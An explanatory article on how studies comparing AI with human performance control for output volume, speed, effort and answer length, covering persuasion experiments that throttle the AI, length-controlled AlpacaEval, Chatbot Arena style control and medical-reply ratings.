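# Controlling for output volume and effort when comparing AI and human performance

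## What does it mean to give an AI and a human the same budget?

Researchers often measure an AI system's ability by comparing its scores with people's on the same task, such as persuading a stranger, tutoring a pupil, forecasting an election or repairing a program. The two sides seldom work under the same conditions. An AI usually writes faster and at greater length than a person and can easily try again, while the person may have had weeks to prepare. So when the AI scores higher, part of the gap may come from how much it produced or how many resources it used, rather than from doing each piece of work better. Sometimes the people have the advantage, and the scores understate what the AI can do.

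Suppose an AI and a person each write one message in favour of a policy. The AI writes 300 words containing ten factual claims in one second. The person writes 50 words containing two claims in 90 seconds. The AI's message raises readers' agreement with the policy by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and the person's raises it by 3. The AI does better per message, but the two could also be compared per word, per claim or per second of writing time.

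| Points of agreement gained | AI | Person | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| per message | 6 | 3 | AI |
| per 100 words | 2 | 6 | person |
| per claim | 0.6 | 1.5 | person |
| per minute of writing | 360 | 2 | AI |
| per minute of the reader's time | 4.8 | 14.4 | person |
| per dollar of writing | 750 | 4 | AI |
| per dollar of writing and fact-checking | 1.2 | 1.7 | person |

The person comes out ahead in four of the seven rows, though every row compares the same two messages. The reading row assumes a silent reading speed of 240 words a minute, the average from earlier research cited in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (Brysbaert and Vantieghem, 2023). At that speed, the AI's message takes 75 seconds to read and the person's takes 12.5.

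The dollar rows need more assumptions. One is that 300 words is roughly 400 tokens, the units of text in which a language model reads and writes. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scanned financial records, gives a list price of $20 per million tokens written for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5, so the AI's message costs 0.8 cents. A writer paid $30 an hour costs 75 cents for 90 seconds. If a fact-checker on the same wage spends a minute on each claim, checking adds $5 to the AI's cost and $1 to the person's, which makes the AI's message the more expensive one.

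*GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, compares human and model costs in two ways. The naive ratio divides the human expert's cost by the model's. The fuller ratio assumes that an expert reviews each piece of the model's work, at an average of 109 minutes and $86, and has the model try again when the work falls short. The model's cost per usable piece is then (M + R)/w, where M is the cost of generating the work, R is the cost of reviewing it, and w is the model's win rate. If w is one half, review alone costs $172 per usable piece.

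The message lengths in the example are close to real ones. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and elite competitive debaters argued about British policy with members of the public by text. The debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI averaged 294 words in under a second. The price of human time varied widely, as the researchers paid crowd workers £12 an hour and professional canvassers £140.

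### What each side can spend

A *budget* is whatever a participant may use on a task. The kinds that matter most are words, claims, time, attempts, tokens, computing, money and preparation. Words and claims are also output. *Output volume* is how much a participant produces, counted in words, messages, claims, forecasts or submissions. *Throughput* is output volume per unit of time. In the example, the AI's throughput is 300 words a second and the person's is about 33 words a minute.

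In a *matched comparison*, both sides have the same amount of at least one named budget. A study can often match only one, because matching one budget usually makes another unequal. If both writers are limited to 50 words, the AI finishes in a fraction of a second while the person needs 90 seconds. If both have 90 seconds, the AI, at its usual rate, could write 27,000 words, which would take nearly two hours to read. If both have 75 cents, the AI can write more than ninety messages and send the best one.

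A token count covers much more than the words a model writes. According to Anthropic, reading the prompt, processing files, thinking and writing all count toward the same total. Most of these tokens never reach the reader. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 read nearly 2.5 million tokens per attempt, much of it repeated text, and generated about 16,000, roughly a third of which were reasoning.

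*Effort* is how much work of any kind a participant puts into a task. People's effort is hard to observe and depends on what they stand to gain. In some AI models, effort is a setting that the user chooses. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that this setting controls how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, how much it verifies and how much it does before checking in with the user.

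More effort normally means more tokens, but not necessarily more time. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) timed AI agents that operate a desktop computer by mouse and keyboard. When they raised Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview from low to medium effort, it generated 4,125 tokens instead of 1,598, but the average task took 268 seconds instead of 492. At low effort, the model kept repeating actions that had already failed. Raising the effort also raised its score from 33.6% to 57.6%, so capping its tokens to save time would have made it slower and less successful.

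A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used 89 million tokens per attempt and cost $235, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 used 211 million and cost $105. A token budget also leaves out the computing that agents use to run experiments. When METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, set agents to speed up the training of a small language model, these experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs.

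Preparation is the hardest of these to equalise. The debaters who faced AI in the persuasion study had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and a say in which issues they would argue. The AI had a prompt and had been trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It is not obvious what an equal amount of preparation would be. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) raise the same problem for games in *Leveling the Playing Field*, asking whether both players must have practised for the same number of hours and whether one may consult a library of openings. Before IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, its engineers had prepared it for the openings they expected from him. Kasparov complained that he had had no access to its earlier games.

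Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. They also point out a double standard, in that deeper calculation or wider knowledge counts as skill when people play each other but can look unfair in a machine. Their conclusion seems right, but it is an argument against matching everything at once, and a study still answers a definite question if it names one budget and equalises it.

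### Why one score is one point on a curve

Dividing a score by a budget, as the table above does, assumes that the score grows in proportion to the budget. At 2 points per 100 words, a 50-word message from the AI would score 1 point, but it might score 4 if the AI opens with its best argument and the other 250 words add little. In that case the AI also beats the person at equal length, and the person's lead per word is an artefact of the division. Researchers can test this by having the AI write 50 words.

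A *score curve*, written s(x), is the score a participant reaches after spending an amount x. In its notes on measuring agents, METR writes s_A(x) for the AI agent and s_H(x) for the human, where x can be money, tokens or time. The invented study measured s_A(300) = 6 and s_H(50) = 3, with x in words. A matched comparison would set s_A(50) against s_H(50), or s_A(300) against s_H(300), but the study didn't measure s_A(50) or s_H(300).

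How much the budget matters depends on how steeply the score rises with spending. If more spending hardly changes the score, METR accepts the raw score. If the score is still rising, a single result partly reflects where the researchers decided to stop. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) liken a test with a small token limit and a single try to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. They recommend reporting capability as a function of the compute allowed.

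Curves can also cross, so who performs better can depend on the budget. Cole and colleagues ran their models at time limits from 1/128 of the full allowance upwards. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth, the two tied at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 at the full limit. When the budget was measured in tokens, Astra scored highest at every count its runs reached. When it was measured in dollars, a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored highest between about $0.33 and $50 per attempt. Human and AI curves can cross too. METR thinks that on most tasks today the agent's curve flattens sooner than the human's, so agents do well on small budgets and people on large ones.

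Two studies can report the same total budget x and still test different things, because an agent can use it all on one long run or split it among several short ones. On five of their tasks, Cole and colleagues compared a single full-length run with the better of two half-length runs, chosen by each run's score on practice cases. The single run scored 5.7 points higher. McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where the agent works step by step in a persistent environment.

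### Confounders and mediators

Budget differences come from either the study's rules or the AI's own behavior. A *confounder* is a difference that the study imposes and that affects the score, such as a deadline for the people but not for the AI. (Statisticians usually keep the word for a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, but in experiments that compare AI with people, confounders usually come from the study's own rules.) A *mediator* is something the AI itself changes that then affects the outcome, such as reply length when the AI writes longer replies and these persuade more people.

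The speed gap in the persuasion study probably comes from both the platform and the participants. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human side, and their human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. The researchers acknowledge that the interface may have slowed people down compared with settings where they can paste in prepared answers. The rest of the gap comes from the participants themselves, since a debater can't write 294 words in a second, as a language model will when asked to persuade someone.

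Removing a confounder shows who would score higher under the same rules, which is what most readers take a comparison to mean. Removing a mediator, such as reply length, changes the question from the *total effect* of swapping a person for an AI to the *direct effect*. The total effect covers everything that comes with the swap, including long replies, while the direct effect is what remains when length is equal. A campaign choosing between a chatbot and a team of canvassers cares about the total effect, because it will get the long replies too. Someone who wants to know whether the AI argues better, sentence for sentence, needs the direct effect.

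Controlling for length can increase the AI's measured lead as well as reduce it. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this kind of increase with simulated data in which education raises the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points in total. Education also reduces smoking, and smoking raises the risk. Adjusting for smoking raises the apparent effect of education to 13 points, because it removes the one route by which education was protective. If the AI wrote longer replies and their length bored readers, adjusting for length would inflate its advantage in the same way.

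### Four ways to match

Researchers have four main ways of dealing with unequal budgets.

1. They can limit one side. Hackenburg and colleagues did so by *throttling* the AI, which means forcing it to produce at a human pace, a human length or both, and its lead over coached debaters disappeared.
2. They can adjust statistically, letting both sides produce what they like and then estimating the score at equal length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, use such a *length control* to ask which of two AI answers an automated judge would prefer if both were equally long.
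3. They can compare whole score curves, measuring both sides at several budgets and reporting who leads at each. This takes more work than the alternatives, since people have to do the task at every budget as well.
4. They can convert everything to a common unit, usually money. METR prices tokens, experiments and human labour in dollars, which lets it look for an agent's *expenditure horizon*, the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a human with the same money.

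Statistical adjustment is unreliable when AI and human outputs don't overlap in length. If every AI message runs to about 300 words and every human one to about 50, any estimate for short AI messages depends on the formula the analyst chose. Throttling avoids this by making the AI produce short messages, but a limit can change how the AI works as well as how much it does. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours to design an aircraft instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points, even though 38 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The model paced itself according to the deadline it was given. People plan around deadlines too, and METR advises telling both sides their budget before they start.

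## Do judges prefer longer answers, whoever wrote them?

Many comparisons of AI with people rely on a judge's opinion of a text rather than an objective score. The judge may be a person, such as a doctor rating a reply to a patient, or a language model choosing the better of two answers. Both kinds of judge usually favour the longer text, though not in every study, and the longer text is usually the AI's.

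The best-known example is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). It took 195 questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians volunteer answers, and put them to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Health professionals who didn't know who had written each reply preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. On five-point scales, they rated the chatbot's replies 4.13 for quality and 3.65 for empathy, compared with 3.26 and 2.15 for the physicians' replies. But the chatbot's replies were also much longer, averaging 211 words to the physicians' 52.

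Ayers and colleagues looked separately at the longer physician replies to see how much length mattered. Evaluators preferred the chatbot in 78.6% of all cases, in 71.4% when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and in 62.0% when it was among the longest quarter. The replies were still far from equal in length, because the longest quarter of physician replies began at 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's had at least 168. Physicians who wrote more may also have taken more care, so the narrower gap may not be purely an effect of length.

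### Which advantages of length are merits?

A longer reply contains more content, looks like more work and is more likely to include what a particular reader needs. Extra content improves a reply if it is correct and relevant. When someone asked about bleach in their eye, the physician advised flushing it and gave the number for Poison Control. The chatbot added that the rinse should last at least 15 minutes and listed symptoms that call for urgent care. All three evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply, and a patient might well agree.

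The appearance of effort is harder to classify. If judges are supposed to rate information, favoring an answer because it seems to have taken more effort is a bias. If they are rating empathy, this is less clearly a bias, because a patient may feel better for thinking that someone took time over the question. But length is poor evidence of effort when a machine wrote the text.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) asked trained coders to examine 65 of the reply pairs that Ayers and colleagues had used. The largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed, with physicians scoring 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11 on a three-point scale. The chatbot's replies also contained more medical information and validated the patient's feelings more. Members of the public rated the chatbot's replies as more empathic, but since the replies still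 differed greatly in length, we can't tell from the ratings how much of that difference came from apparent effort and how much from content.

Patients sometimes want more than physicians write. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, a study of questions from bariatric patients, patients rated the length of answers from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long). Physicians' answers scored 2.4 and the AI's 3.4, so patients found the physicians' answers too short and the AI's slightly too long. The AI also scored 4.5 for completeness, against the physicians' 3.4, so some of its extra length was evidently useful.

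Experiments can separate padding from content more cleanly. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave AI judges two kinds of pairs. In one, the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. In the other, the shorter answer was a truncated version of the longer one. A judge that follows length alone would choose the longer answer in both cases, while a judge of quality would choose the complete answer over the truncated one but would not favour the padded one. All five judges could recognise a more complete answer. Anthropic's Claude came closest to judging by quality, choosing the complete answer 96% of the time and leaning slightly against the padded one.

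Extra content can still mislead a judge that doesn't check it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested AI judges on pairs of answers about images and found that the judges favoured the more informative answer even when it was wrong. Their accuracy was above 65% when the more informative answer was wrong in about a third of pairs, but fell to slightly above chance when it was wrong in half.

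### How strong is the preference?

A judge may often pick the longer answer because it is better, so the habit alone doesn't show bias. One way to measure length bias is to compare the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer and when it is shorter. If a judge is right 80% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second, the length bias is 20 percentage points. Another way is to check how often the judge picks the longer answer in pairs that people consider equally good.

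In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time when human annotators called a tie and it did not. The rate ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models on pairs of spoken answers that people had rated equal, and every model tended to prefer the longer one.

Human judges also prefer longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which evaluates spoken dialogue, measured a length bias of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in AI judges. In *PRIMEAPE*, two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured longer answers slightly less than the human annotators did. Replacing an AI judge with a person will therefore often reduce the bias but not remove it.

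The preference can change scores substantially. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had AI models rank medical answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better on one dataset and 3 places better in six-turn conversations on another. These figures compare answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, and they control for which model wrote each answer. But they are correlations, so they also include any gain from longer answers being better in other ways.

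Other studies found little or no effect. *DeepRepoQA* (2026) compared human and AI scores for answers about software projects, and answer length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between them. In *SENSE-7* (2025), people held 695 conversations with AI systems, and reply length had no significant effect on how much empathy they perceived. Even the system with the shortest replies averaged about 650 characters a reply, or roughly 100 words. Length may matter less once a reply is long enough to cover the main points. If so, the 52-word physician replies were at a particular disadvantage.

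### Removing length with a formula

Length can easily distort scores on AlpacaEval, an automated test of language models. An AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. The model's win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring its answer. Dubois and colleagues ran the baseline model against itself with different prompts. Its win rate was 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

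Their length control begins with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability that model m beats baseline b on instruction x:

P(m wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

The function logistic(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) turns any number into a probability. The first term is the difference in the two models' general strength. In the second term, Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how much length affects this pair's results. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so each further increase in length matters less. In the third term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction, and the ψ values let difficulty affect the two models differently.

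After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero. The length term vanishes, and the average over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate:

100 × average over x of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x]

Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with θ_m − θ_b = −0.4, that φ = 1.2, and that the difficulty term is zero for a given instruction. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 1.2 × tanh(1) = 0.91. The total is 0.51, which gives the model a 63% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the weaker model is favored only because its answer is longer. An answer two standard deviations longer would raise its chance only from 63% to 68%.

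With length control, the baseline model's score varied only between 41.9% and 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. Length control also moved a June 2023 version of GPT-4 that gave short answers up 20 places on the leaderboard, as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, increased from 0.94 to 0.98. That comparison covered only 38 models, and the increase just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

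A simpler method averages the model's win rates from two groups of comparisons, those where it wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less. This method raised the correlation only to 0.95, and it becomes unstable when one group is nearly empty.

Developers can still game length control. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and left only its best ones intact. The formula treated the losses as an effect of short length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large values of φ lowered the win rate to 12.2%. Ordinary instructions about length can also change the score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing the length it asked for.

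### Style control in the Chatbot Arena

In August 2024, Chatbot Arena applied a similar correction to its human votes. The site's usual Bradley-Terry model gives each AI model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' strengths. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Length had by far the largest effect.

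The two corrections measure length differently. Chatbot Arena divides the difference between two answers' lengths by the sum of those lengths, so a 20-token gap counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Chatbot Arena also estimates one length effect from all its votes, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate φ for each model, which can show that padding helps one model more than another.

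After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models, dropped below most of the leading ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Dubois and colleagues calculated AlpacaEval's correlation of 0.98 using Arena votes from before this adjustment, so their correction brought an AI judge closer to human voters who themselves preferred longer answers. This suggests that the AI judge gave length more weight than people did, but not that people gave it the right weight.

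Chen, Chiang and colleagues have since extended Arena's style control to emoji and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, and Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control for a rival leaderboard. In 2026, researchers also used length adjustments to audit judges, without producing a corrected ranking. *DeepRepoQA*, for example, uses a regression to separate the effect of length from the effects of the system and the quality being scored.

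### Does length control punish useful detail?

A regression that controls for length removes the effect of everything that goes with length, whether that is repetition or advice to rinse an eye for 15 minutes. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a worked explanation may make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. A model that explains its reasoning could then lose credit for it. The same problem arises in persuasion, where word count may be a mediator.

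Comparing answers as if they were equally long is sensible for a leaderboard, because developers could otherwise raise their scores by padding. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplifying assumption. A hospital choosing who should answer patients' messages needs the total effect, including any effect of length, as does the campaign choosing between a chatbot and canvassers. The hospital should look at the raw ratings and check separately whether the additional content is accurate.

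*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes stating the desired length in the instruction, because many questions don't imply one. Both writers then know the limit and can decide what to include. For comparisons between AI and people, this seems better than a statistical correction because judges see the shorter text the AI writes, as they do with throttling.

### Making the texts alike before anyone judges them

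Researchers can also standardise presentation. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) compared research proposals by AI with those by specialists in language processing. All the proposals followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in a common style before specialists reviewed them blind. The reviewers judged the AI's ideas more novel and slightly less feasible. Standardising the format makes polish or layout a less likely explanation for the result, but reviewers may still favour proposals with more detail under each heading.

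Studies of medical advice have tried to match the length of AI and human answers directly. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human provider. Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, told three chatbots to keep to 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came close, but Claude averaged 198 words. Cancer specialists still rated all three chatbots' replies above the physicians' for quality and empathy.

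Length matching has not become standard. *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (2026) compared an AI reply of about 290 words with a human one of about 55, and cautions that the difference affects how to interpret the expert ratings. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, pooled four studies and found that AI led in empathy by about one standard deviation. They also found that AI's replies tended to be longer, so length probably explains part of that lead.

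*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) compared how three AI models and people with a background in psychology gave emotional support in reply to 101 Reddit posts. Only the models had a length limit, which was 150 words. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it and averaged 234 words, the same as the people, while the other two models wrote much less. Raters found all three models' replies more empathic than the people's.

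| Study | Writer | Average words | Quality | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | Physicians | 52 | 3.26 | 2.15 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 211 | 4.13 | 3.65 |
| Chen and colleagues | Physicians | 125 | 3.00 | 2.43 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.25 | 3.17 |
| | GPT-4 | 140 | 3.52 | 3.28 |
| | Claude | 198 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | People with a psychology background | 234 | – | 3.71 |
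| | GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | – | 4.18 |
| | Llama 3.1 | 147 | – | 4.14 |
| | Qwen 2.5 | 166 | – | 4.20 |

GPT-3.5 answered questions from the same forum in both medical studies. It led physicians in quality by 0.87 points when it wrote four times as much and by 0.25 when the lengths were similar. Its lead in empathy fell from 1.50 to 0.74. The questions and raters differed, so the whole change can't be attributed to length, but a smaller lead is what one would expect if length had inflated the earlier result. Chen and colleagues also matched only the average lengths. Physicians' replies varied much more in length than the chatbots', so many individual pairs still differed in length.

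Length doesn't explain why judges rated AI replies as more empathetic even when they were as short as the human replies or shorter. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the models have learned a formula that people like. About nine in ten AI replies restated the poster's situation and validated their feelings before giving advice and information, compared with 61% of human replies.

Evaluators can also prefer shorter human answers to longer AI ones. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 with physicians at a German hospital's drug information centre on 70 questions from health professionals. The physicians' answers ran to 77 words and the chatbot's to 186, yet all three blinded evaluators preferred the physicians' answers and found more factual errors in the chatbot's. The evaluators had medical training and were told to consider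 scientific validity and penalise irrelevant material. The physicians also had more support than forum volunteers, since a team drafted each answer and a senior physician approved it.

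## How much of AI's advantage in persuasion comes from saying more, faster?

Researchers can measure whether people changed their minds in persuasion experiments, so they don't need a judge to decide which text is better. The main evidence on how far volume explains AI's success comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who first posted their results in June 2026 and later revised them. They registered their plans before collecting data, then ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people.

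Three of the experiments concerned political attitudes. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy stances, such as raising the state pension age. A program then paired each of them with an AI or a human persuader for a text chat, without telling them which. Chats typically took 14 minutes and ran for 2 to 10 turns, each consisting of one message from the participant and one reply. Participants then rated their agreement again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

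The AI persuaders were leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They were prompted to persuade by providing information, the strategy that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found most effective.

### The people the AI beat

The AI was more persuasive than each of the five groups of people it was compared with. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for its lead over each group, meaning the range of leads reasonably compatible with the data.

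| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 4 days' notice, about 13 practice chats | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 paid hours of research, about 5 practice chats | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
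| Coached elite debaters | 43 | £30 | about 6 weeks' notice, 16 paid hours of preparation, about 25 practice chats | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 online workers who competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

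All but the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. This bonus averaged between £8 and £10. Weak motivation therefore probably doesn't explain their losses.

The averages don't seem to hide a few people who could beat the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect in the first two experiments, and the best was 9.9 points, 4.0 below the AI's. Their method pulls extreme individual results towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. But when they removed this adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the roughly 16 expected by chance. The AI was also more persuasive on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

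### Coaching the debaters

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap by training the humans and restricting the AI. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had shifted the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old transcript and see what the AI would have written there.

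The debaters learned to write more like the AI. Their messages grew by about 10 words (19%), and they made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation (a 54% increase). But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +2.5).

If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to about 4.6, while the AI made around 37. The AI wrote its 294-word replies almost instantly, so coaching could not have enabled the debaters to match its output by typing.

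### How the throttling worked

In the second part of the experiment, the researchers instead slowed the AI down and shortened its messages. They set targets of 92 seconds and 51 words per message, close to the debaters' averages before coaching.

A program delayed each message by a random time drawn from a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with its extremes cut off. Reply times therefore varied, as a person's would.

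Length was harder to control, because the models followed word limits only loosely. Some kept writing too much and others too little. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore gave up on matching each message and matched the average over the whole study, by changing each model's word limit daily:

ℓ_t = (E − p_t · M_t) / (1 − p_t)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M_t is the model's average so far, and p_t is the share of the planned sample already collected. The result, ℓ_t, is the average length the model's remaining messages must have for its overall average to equal E.

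Suppose a model has averaged 60 words per message by the time 40% of the sample is in. Its next word limit is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, which is 45. If it averaged 45 words for the rest of the study, its final average would be 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51. But if it exceeds the limit and averages 50 words per message over the next 20% of the sample, its running average is then 56.7 words, and the formula lowers the limit to 42.5.

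This equalizes the average message length but not the length in individual conversations. In the example, people who took part early received longer messages than people who took part late. The corrections can also become large near the end. A model that has averaged 54 words with 90% of the sample collected would have to write 24-word messages from then on.

### The lead disappears

The unrestricted AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The throttled AI tied with them (difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

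Volume and speed may not explain the AI's whole lead, even though the throttled AI and the debaters tied in the estimates. The top of the interval is 1.6 points, so the throttled AI may have kept as much as 39% of its original 4.1-point lead. The bottom of the interval would put it behind the debaters by about the same number of points. The percentage is calculated as if the 4.1-point lead were exact, but that estimate has its own margin of error.

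*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026), a review from the research organisation Forethought, describes the experiment as adding boosts for the humans and handicaps for the AI until the two sides matched. The experiment did use both, but the handicaps closed most of the gap. Coaching made the humans about 1 point more persuasive at best guess, while throttling made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5). The throttling estimate compares the AI with a throttled version of itself, so it doesn't depend on how good the human opponents were. It is the study's strongest evidence that the AI's output volume and speed matter.

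Throttling cut the AI's messages by about five-sixths but reduced its persuasive effect by only about 30%. Adding the AI's lead to the coached debaters' effect gives about 13.8 points for the unrestricted AI and 9.7 for the throttled one. The first 50 words of a reply seem to add far more to its persuasive effect than the next 240.

### Length, delay or forced brevity?

The researchers shortened the AI's messages and delayed them at the same time. They didn't test short, instant messages or long, delayed ones, so the 4.2 points could come from either change or from both.

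Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested the effect of length separately. They asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and had GPT-4 argue against it. In one version, the researchers told the model to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. It wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made 17.7 claims instead of 26.2, with no detectable loss of effect. The only instruction that substantially reduced the model's effect was to persuade without facts or arguments.

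This result is compatible with the throttling result, even though it looks like evidence against an effect of length. Costello and colleagues planned their sample for an 80% chance of detecting a loss of half the effect, so they could easily have missed a loss of 30%. Their concise AI also wrote considerably more than the throttled AI, which produced roughly 330 words per conversation. The concise AI dropped half its words but only a third of its claims, so much of what it cut was probably padding.

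Slowing an AI's answers could make people rate it better or worse. In an experiment with 240 people using an AI assistant for writing and advice, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, made the assistant wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before answering. People who waited only 2 seconds rated its answers as less thoughtful and less useful, and many took a longer wait as a sign of deliberation. But *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) found that virtual characters seemed less competent and less engaging when they were slow. Even the 20-second wait was far shorter than the throttled AI's 92 seconds, and people who may think they are talking to a human might expect to wait.

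Participants' ratings in the persuasion study show the same mixture. Throttling made the AI seem 7.5 points more human but the conversation 6.4 points less enjoyable. Seeming more human might make the AI more persuasive, while a less enjoyable conversation might make it less so. If the delay made the AI less persuasive overall, then less of the 4.2-point loss came from saying less.

The throttling may also have made the AI less persuasive for reasons other than lower volume. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that limiting a model's output length through its prompt can make it less persuasive. The AI's prompt specified an information-based strategy, which suits long replies, and nobody looked for the strategy that works best in 50 words. The debaters wrote at their natural length, which they had practised. A model with a prompt designed for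 short messages might have beaten them, in which case the tie understates how well AI argues at equal length.

### More claims, same effect

Throttling matched message length but not conversation length. The throttled AI's chats averaged 6.4 turns, almost as many as the unrestricted AI's 6.5, while the coached debaters' averaged 4.7. However, coaching had lengthened the debaters' replies to about 61 words after the researchers set the AI's target, which partly offsets the AI's extra turns.

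| | Coached debaters | Throttled AI | Unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 61 | 51 | 294 |
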